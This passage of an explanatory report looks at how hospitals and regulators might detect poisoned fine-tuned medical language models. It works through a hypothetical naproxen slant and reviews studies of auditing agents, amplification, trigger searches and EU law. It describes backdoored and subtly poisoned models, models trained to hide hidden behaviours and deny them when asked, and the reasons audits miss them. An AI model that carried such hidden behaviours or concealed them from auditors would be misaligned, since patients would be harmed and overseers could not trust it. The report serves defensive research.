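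Many of the missed models produced the planted content only occasionally. The full audit identified 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced it in at least 60 per cent of answers, but only 11 of the other 55. Access to the models' hidden states helped to find the task only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

The auditor also has to include the target task on the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean.

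### Would a drug recur visibly enough?

Both stages would probably miss the naproxen slant. Suppose the next word in a draft must be either "naproxen" or "paracetamol", and fine-tuning raises the probability of naproxen from 4 to 12 per cent. The divergence at that word is about 0.011. If fine-tuning also raises the probability of opening a letter with "Dear" from 10 to 90 per cent, the divergence there is about 0.37, more than 30 times as large. The first stage would mostly measure the hospital's house style. It might not reach the drug at all, since it compares only 64 tokens and discharge instructions can be much longer.

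Clean training on similar tasks also made the search harder in Sun and colleagues' experiments. When they retrained 12 poisoned models with clean examples from 40 or 100 of the listed tasks instead of 20, the audit named the right task for at most two models, down from eight. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight, but generating the answers took about three times as much compute. In the invented hospital, all the clean records are discharge letters, so fine-tuning would probably shift the model on every complaint the auditor listed.

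In the second stage, naproxen would appear in about 12 per cent of the answers, far below the 60 per cent threshold. The auditor could narrow the task to discharge advice for patients in pain. If these were one patient in five and received all the naproxen, the candidate would recommend it to 60 per cent of them, just reaching the threshold. But a base model that recommended naproxen to 4 per cent of all patients, all of them in pain, would recommend it to 20 per cent of patients in pain. The word would appear in about 18 of the base model's 90 answers, and the method would discard it because the base model already used it.

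Two of Sun and colleagues' models went undetected for this reason. Their planted word was "Birds", which the base model also used in its verses. Even the much larger slants that Yang and colleagues produced could go undetected. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.3 recommended ibuprofen with warfarin to 3 per cent of patients, so 90 independent answers from it would have only about a 6 per cent chance of containing no such recommendation.

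The comparison with the base model can't simply be dropped, because without it the second stage raised false alarms on 28 of the 30 clean models. An auditor could instead compare how often each word appears in answers from the candidate and a clean twin, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. The version they tested is better suited to detecting a brand name that the base model never uses, or a stock phrase repeated in the poisoned examples. It would probably not detect lower accuracy on questions about fever, because wrong answers to different questions need not share any words.

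### Leaving the search to an agent

An auditing agent is a language model that chooses its own next step and can use tools. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built one from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could read training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question the base and fine-tuned models, run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. At the end, it gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

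Egler and colleagues ran more than 1,400 audits on eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five benign ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Detection rate with no false alarms (%) | Detection rate at 1% false positives (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 0.563 |
| Training examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 0.849 |
| Questions and training examples | 5.6 | 20.3 | 0.788 |
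| The same, with a benchmark the agent can adapt | 45.3 | 47.7 | 0.865 |
| All of these, with data summaries and code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 0.811 |

The main result is a detection rate of 56.2 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The agent ran only 100 audits of benign models with each set of tools, so 1 per cent is one false alarm. Even if the audits were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. The audits also covered only five benign models, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would treat others.

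The agent was barely better than guessing when it could only question the model, so this kind of audit would be of little use to a hospital that downloaded a model without its training data. A hospital that has the data could benefit from running several audits. In audits that used only questions and training examples, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent when a second agent reviewed ten audits and then gave its own score.

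The agent detected each of the eight malicious models at least some of the time. It had the most difficulty with subliminal learning, where the data look harmless, but it also struggled with datasets that disguised their harmful content and with one in which only 1 per cent of the examples were harmful. Reading a few examples seldom revealed the harmful 1 per cent, but a summary of the whole dataset did. Such a summary could help detect the invented hospital's poisoned data, provided it counted how often the letters recommended each drug.

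Benign models sometimes received high scores because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened their safeguards. One trained on text in Kashmiri, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. None of the 13 models was a poisoned medical model, and the agent's instructions were about harmful requests and general misconduct. A hospital would have to tell the agent to look for changes in treatment advice as well, and nobody has measured how well it would find them.

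### Later tests of auditing agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more varied behaviours. Its 56 models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, but none is medical. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, could make ten guesses about each audited model's hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of audits when the agent could only chat with the audited model. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so these results don't measure the false-positive rate. An agent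 that made ten guesses about a medical model with no hidden behaviour might produce ten false leads.

Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. The average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing. Poisoned discharge letters are demonstrations too, but they don't teach a model to hide what it has learned. Before the training against confessing, the models often admitted their behaviour when asked. A hospital could therefore ask the candidate model which drugs it tends to favour, although a denial would be weak evidence that it has no such bias.

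Sometimes the agent needed only a hint about the subject to find the behaviour. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. When the agent could only chat with one of these models, it identified the behaviour in one of 16 audits. When it could also see which sparse autoencoder features were active, it succeeded in eight of 16. Some of those features concerned regulation. Across the whole benchmark, however, sparse autoencoders helped little.

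*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a simpler method, in which a language model compares two models' outputs, performed comparably to one based on sparse autoencoders and typically described the differences more abstractly. For a hospital, such a description might be "recommends more medication", which would at least tell the auditor what to start counting.

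### Exaggerating the difference

Amplification makes rare behaviour more frequent so that the auditor needs fewer answers to see it. Aranguri and McGrath introduced it in 2025 in the Goodfire post on rare behaviours. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every possible word a raw score, called a logit. Amplification changes these scores:

amplified score = candidate score + α × (candidate score − base score).

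The number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. The computer draws a word using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

In the earlier choice between naproxen and paracetamol, the chance of naproxen depends on its score minus paracetamol's. This difference is log(0.04/0.96), or −3.18, in the base model and log(0.12/0.88), or −1.99, in the candidate, so fine-tuning raised it by 1.19. With α = 1, amplification adds another 1.19, which brings the difference to −0.81 (after rounding) and the chance of naproxen to 31 per cent. With α = 2, the chance is 59 per cent. A clean twin that still recommended naproxen 4 per cent of the time would stay at 4 per cent for any α.

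After amplification, naproxen would appear in 31 per cent of the drafts, and a reader might notice it without having suspected painkillers. By the earlier sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 27 patients per model, instead of 177, to distinguish the candidate from its twin. This assumes the same probabilities for every patient. If the slant came from a few patients who were almost certain to get naproxen, amplification would raise the naproxen rate much less.

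Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5 per cent of the advice was bad, one in 10,000 of the model's answers to a question about a troubled marriage was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the share to one in 30. An auditor who sampled 100 answers would then have about a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, up from 1 per cent. This is direct evidence that amplification can reveal emergent misalignment in a model trained on medical advice contaminated at the invented hospital's rate. But because the question was not medical, the result doesn't show that amplification can reveal a preference for a drug.

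The text becomes incoherent if α is too large. Parekh reports that this happened at α = 2 or more with small models trained on harmful medical advice. At α = 2, the amplified text had a perplexity of 1.8 million, compared with 58 for a version of the method that filtered the models' hidden states. But no single limit applies to all models. Aranguri and McGrath still got coherent text at α = 20 when they compared a different model with a version from early in its training that differed very little from it.

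Using the same α for the candidate and its twin may not be a fair comparison, because a given α produces a different shift in each fine-tuned model (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). That paper measures the strength of amplification by how far the amplified word probabilities are from the base model's. An auditor could choose a separate α for each model to make this distance equal.

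Amplification can't show how often patients would receive bad advice, because it is designed to make bad advice more frequent. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the true rate of rare harmful behaviour by mixing a model's scores with those of a less safe version. They tested this method on Qwen 3 with 4 billion weights. A hospital could also use amplification to find out what kind of bad advice to look for, then count how often the unamplified candidate gives it.

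Another version of amplification, which *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested on AuditBench, may help when the base model is unavailable, because it can instead use a reference model with a safety instruction. This version seems better suited to revealing misconduct than to revealing a drug preference, since an instruction to be safe might not change which painkiller the reference model recommends.

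### Reading the scores without generating text

Some of the words that fine-tuning promotes remain so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before amplification makes them appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by examining the models' word scores directly. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on about 1,000 ordinary texts, lists the 100 words whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 tokens, and finds which words appear most often on these lists.

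They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI training rewards. The most frequent words were related to at least a third of the beliefs, even though the model had also been trained to hide them. One of these words was "chocolate", from the belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. This belief is quite similar to a preference for one drug.

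An auditor would need a clean twin's list to see whether "naproxen" was unusual, as with the word lists drawn from weights and hidden states. The words that come up also depend on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which were related to a belief about answers in Spanish, so a hospital should probably use clinical notes on many complaints instead of general web pages.

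### What a search for triggers can contribute

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a different kind of search. The researchers built about 800 models with backdoors and tested whether an auditor could recover the triggers. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

The simplest search worked best. It added the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked the additions by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 comparisons. More elaborate searches that used the model's gradients never found it. This kind of search cannot detect a shift that has no trigger. An auditor who already suspects naproxen can count how often the model recommends it.

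One group of models in ToxScreen is close to a trigger-free shift, because they wrote negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person came up, with no added token. The strongest attack on each of the six base models succeeded in 55 to 100 per cent of tests, but in at most 3 per cent when the prompt was about something else. Hughes and colleagues say that a defender who doesn't suspect the target can't see the attack. A medical model could likewise pass tests on every complaint except the one the poisoning targeted.

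Two side effects of the backdoors might carry over. The first is a change in scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, where some models differed from matching clean models by up to 10 points. On three other general benchmarks, the difference mostly stayed within about 2.5 points. Such a shift could warn a hospital without revealing the topic, but measuring it requires a matching clean model, which ToxScreen's auditor isn't supposed to have. Models trained to write negatively tended to score higher than their clean counterparts, so a hospital looking only for lower scores would miss them.

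The second side effect is that some models complied with harmful requests when almost any token was added. Hughes and colleagues consider this a useful warning sign. It is weaker evidence in a fine-tuned medical model, because Egler and colleagues' benign models also lost some of their safeguards.

Sun and colleagues tested a published trigger scanner on poisoning without a trigger. It flagged none of their 18 poisoned models, whose median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of eight clean ones. But the scanner also prompts a model to repeat parts of its training data, and the output of all 18 poisoned models contained fragments of the planted content. An auditor might recover pieces of poisoned discharge letters this way, even from a downloaded model. A letter recommending naproxen for back pain would still look ordinary, though. The same procedure could also expose genuine patient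 records.

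## What can a hospital or regulator check before deployment?

Some checks need the training data, some need the model's weights, and some need only the ability to query the model. The table shows what each party usually has. A clinical count here means giving a model patient cases and counting the treatments it recommends.

| Who | Training data | Base model | Candidate's weights | Checks it can run |
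|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Hospital that fine-tunes its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | All, given enough staff and computing power |
| Hospital that downloads a finished model | No | Only if the publisher names it and it is public | Yes | Clinical counts and answer checks; with the base model, also amplification and comparison of weights |
| Hospital that buys an online service | No | No | No, only a query interface | Clinical counts and answer checks |
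| Regulator | Only if the developer supplies it | Only if the developer supplies it | Only if the developer supplies them | Review of the developer's evidence; clinical counts if it can query the model |

The first two rows slightly overstate access. A hospital that fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI's service has its own training data but cannot inspect the model's weights. A developer with the weights of an open base model seldom has the text that someone else used to train it.

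A hospital that buys a finished product can ask the supplier for more information, such as a count of every drug in the training data or the results of a clean twin. This helps if the supplier is careless, but a dishonest supplier could invent the figures. The hospital should therefore run its own clinical count on private cases, which it can do even if it can only query the model.

A regulator may see medical models from many suppliers, so it could test them all on the same secret cases and learn how much unpoisoned models normally differ. A hospital on its own could learn this only by training many twins.

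### If one model in a thousand is poisoned

If 1 in 1,000 medical models is poisoned, a detector that catches 95 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of clean ones will raise mostly false alarms. Among 100,000 models, it would catch 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 2,498 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its roughly 2,593 alarms, or about 4 per cent, would be correct.

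A pass is more reassuring than an alarm is damning. Of the models that pass, about 1 in 19,500 is poisoned.

A second check can make an alarm much more convincing. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.95 / 0.025, or 38. The odds start at 1 to 999. One alarm raises them to 38 to 999, a probability of about 4 per cent. A second alarm from an equally good, independent check raises them to 1,444 to 999, a probability of 59 per cent. However, requiring both alarms catches only about 90 of the 100 poisoned models, compared with 95 for a single check.

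Nobody knows the true share of poisoned medical models, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of models poisoned | True alarms with one check (%) | True alarms when two independent checks agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 28 | 94 |

Independence means that a false alarm from the first check does not make a false alarm from the second more likely. If the second check instead flagged half of the clean models that the first had flagged, and 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned, only 7 per cent of the models flagged by both checks would be poisoned.

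Two checks of the same answers could easily share errors like this. Suppose a hospital has a large pain clinic that rightly prescribes a lot of naproxen. A drug count might flag a clean model trained on the clinic's letters, and so might a comparison of weights or a language model that judges the same answers against national prescribing habits. All three false alarms would come from the clinic's legitimate prescribing. A provenance check is closer to independent, since the clinic's habits don't affect whether someone altered a record. Checks can also miss the same problem. A database lookup and a language-model judge might both pass a poisoned model's naproxen recommendation because it is defensible for that patient.

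This calculation counts every alarm on an unpoisoned model as false, which is too strict when the alarm is based on a count of clinical errors. If a candidate model recommends naproxen to patients with kidney disease, the hospital should reject the model whether the cause is sabotage or an old template. The low share of true alarms is a bigger problem for a score based on hidden states, because a high score doesn't identify any patient at risk.

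### From cheap checks to expensive ones

A hospital that fine-tunes its own model could run its checks in the following order, which is based on the resources each check requires and what it can reveal. The order is untested.

1. Before training, compare the records with the provenance log, and compare how often each drug appears with the pharmacy's figures. This needs no model and little computing.
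2. Have a clinician read 100 randomly chosen records. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours.
3. After training, give the candidate and the base model the same few hundred private cases and count what they recommend. Most of the cost is in reading the answers.
4. Train a clean twin on records from another year or department and repeat the count. At Erlangen's speed, training the twin would take about two and a half days.
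5. Use amplification on the candidate and the twin to look for topics that the test cases left out, then count recommendations on those topics without amplification.
6. Compare the candidate's weights or hidden states with those of many twins. This could take weeks of computing, so it suits a large developer better than a single hospital.

This order is also safer, because the first two steps can stop poisoned data from reaching the model. A hospital that buys an online service has to start with the clinical count. If it has neither the base model nor a twin, it can compare the product with its own clinicians' decisions on the same cases or with another supplier's model, though either may differ from the product for good reasons.

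### What to do after an alarm

The hospital should delay deployment and repeat the comparison on new patients. If it compared 100 treatments and picked the one with the largest difference, that difference is probably partly due to chance. It should also keep copies of the training data, the logs and the candidate's weights, because an investigator will need them.

If the difference persists and the hospital has a clean twin, the twin can help narrow down the cause. If the twin also recommends naproxen to 12 in every 100 patients, for example, the cause is probably not poison that is only in the candidate's records. The fine-tuning itself may have caused the change, both sets of records may contain the same error, or the base model may already have been faulty. If the base model was faulty, retraining it on screened records would not help, and the hospital would need another base model.

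If only the candidate recommends too much naproxen, the hospital should examine the records that mention it, correct the faulty ones and retrain. Epifano's results suggest that correcting bad examples works better than deleting them. Retraining should start from the original base model instead of the poisoned candidate, because Epifano's repaired models still gave worse medical answers than the base model. Because screening may have missed some of the poison, the hospital must repeat the clinical count on the new candidate, with patients it has not used before.

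A hospital without the training data can't do any of this, but it can ask the supplier to explain the difference, and refuse the product if the explanation depends on evidence the hospital can't check. Refusing a sound model mainly loses the hospital time, because its clinicians can keep writing the letters themselves. But it shouldn't refuse a model because of a hidden-state score alone. At the rates above, doing so would reject about 26 clean models for every poisoned one, so a larger clinical count should come first.

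### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers data poisoning in AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page (April 2026 version), these systems must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but only "where appropriate". In the instructions for use, developers must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used.

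These are general measures. Article 15 does not require a test for trigger-free shifts, or set a number of patients or a permitted error rate. Its wording does not rule out declaring an overall examination score, which can hide a slant. The article does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which could eventually be more specific.

Article 15 also treats accidents and attacks separately. One paragraph covers resilience to errors and faults, and another covers resilience to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. An old template that lists naproxen and a malicious edit that adds it would fall under different paragraphs, even though both could produce the same model. It is unclear whether an employee with permission to write the records counts as an unauthorised third party. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness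 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in both provisions.

Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has turned the article into a checklist, *Article 15*. It asks whether the developer has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The checklist is the institute's interpretation, not law. A developer could probably answer yes to both questions without ever counting how often the model recommends each drug.

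These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that this group includes medical devices and that the earlier date was 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the date and cites delays in preparing technical standards. Some hospitals may face a different date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) has a separate entry for systems intended for public authorities, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under the same provision.

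Article 15 might not cover the invented hospital's discharge assistant, because the assistant may not count as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical AI tool is high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into draft notes, are medical devices. Some have concluded that a tool that only writes a first draft for a doctor to approve is not, though opinion seems to be moving the other way. The discharge assistant also writes first drafts, but it recommends drugs in them, so it is harder to argue that it isn't a medical device.

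The rules could change again before August 2028. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law gives equal protection. A separate reform of medical-device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would go further. A specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, that the reform would give device law precedence over the AI Act for medical AI. The proposal was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules adapted to medical AI, though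 the committee's position is not law.

### American and other guidance

Abtahi and colleagues looked for gaps in the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI software that counts as a medical device, and in American and European privacy law. They conclude that clinical validation and regulatory approval rarely require tests of resistance to deliberate attack. Their conclusion is weaker evidence than the guidance itself, and it does not establish what the agency's current documents on cybersecurity and AI-enabled devices require, or what UK or international device guidance requires. A developer seeking approval under those rules should check the regulators' own texts for a specific test.

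American officials know about the risk. In March 2025, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality posted a summary of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* on its patient-safety site, but the summary doesn't require hospitals to do anything.

### Evidence and proposals in the JMIR framework

Abtahi and colleagues also propose a framework for defending health care AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. Drawing on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a system, typically with a success rate of at least 60 per cent. But they define success as malicious behaviour on inputs that contain a trigger, so these figures are of little use for judging trigger-free shifts. Many of the experiments also used standard text or image collections instead of medical data.

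Some researchers argue that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the training data does not. They reason that a model trained on its data three to five times processes 250 poisoned examples 750 to 1,250 times in total, which is enough to plant a backdoor however much clean data there is. But the clean examples are repeated just as often, so repetition leaves the ratio unchanged. The fever experiments, in which extra correct examples weakened the poison, are a better guide for a hospital worried about behaviour changes that occur without a trigger.

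Poisoned records that are hard to detect in pooled data may be detectable in one hospital's data. In another of their examples, one of 50 hospitals adds 250 poisoned records to its 20,000 genuine ones. The poison makes up only 0.025 per cent of the pooled data, which they call entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection. But if all 250 records recommend naproxen, which normally appears in 4 per cent of records, the rate rises to 5.2 per cent in that hospital's data, compared with 4.02 per cent in the pool. The hospital's increase is more than eight times the standard error. Whoever pools the data should therefore count drugs separately for each hospital and compare each hospital with its own earlier figures, because hospitals also differ for ordinary reasons.

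In the closest of the framework's eight hypothetical attack scenarios to the naproxen case, an insider slips 100 to 200 biased examples into the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a clinical model. The model then favours certain drugs when a patient's record contains subtle cues. Abtahi and colleagues have medium confidence in this scenario, meaning that it is based on similar studies in related fields.

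Abtahi and colleagues' main proposal, MEDLEY, has several different models answer the same clinical question and asks people to investigate when the models disagree. For a clinical language model, the group might include GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and a specialised medical model. This could help when the base model itself is poisoned, because a model from another developer is less likely to share the poison than a clean twin built on the same base. But sound models disagree too, as Yang and colleagues' untouched models did about the Covid-19 vaccine, so a hospital would soon have too few clinicians to investigate every disagreement. Abtahi and colleagues label all their MEDLEY designs unvalidated and have not assessed their cost or whether clinics could use them.

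### Checking again after each update

A model may change after it passes its tests, because the hospital trains it on new letters or an online supplier replaces it without notice. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it can store a checksum of the tested weights file and confirm that the file in use matches. For an online service, the hospital can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available and announce any change.

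MEDLEY includes comparing the current version with the two before it. That should reveal a sudden change but could miss a slow one. Suppose eight updates each raise the naproxen rate by one percentage point, taking it from 4 to 12 per cent. Detecting the first increase would take about 6,700 unpaired cases per model, but detecting the whole rise would take only 177. The hospital should therefore also compare every version with the same well-tested version.

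More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With a 2.5 per cent false-positive rate and a new version checked every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 26 per cent, if the errors are independent. Repeating the count on new patients before acting would remove many of them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so passing a single test before launch is not enough. The European Parliament's health committee wants to exempt certain updates from a full new assessment under medical device law, which may reduce outside review. If a poisoned update were exempt, the hospital's own tests might be the only ones run on it.

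Training the model on its own letters is particularly dangerous. Once doctors have signed the drafts, next year's training set may contain thousands of them, with naproxen in 12 per cent. The provenance log would show no tampering, and the pharmacy's figures would no longer reveal the problem, because the pharmacy would have dispensed the extra naproxen. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system. A hospital can mark every letter the model drafted, limit how many enter the next training set, and compare drug counts with figures from before the model came into use.
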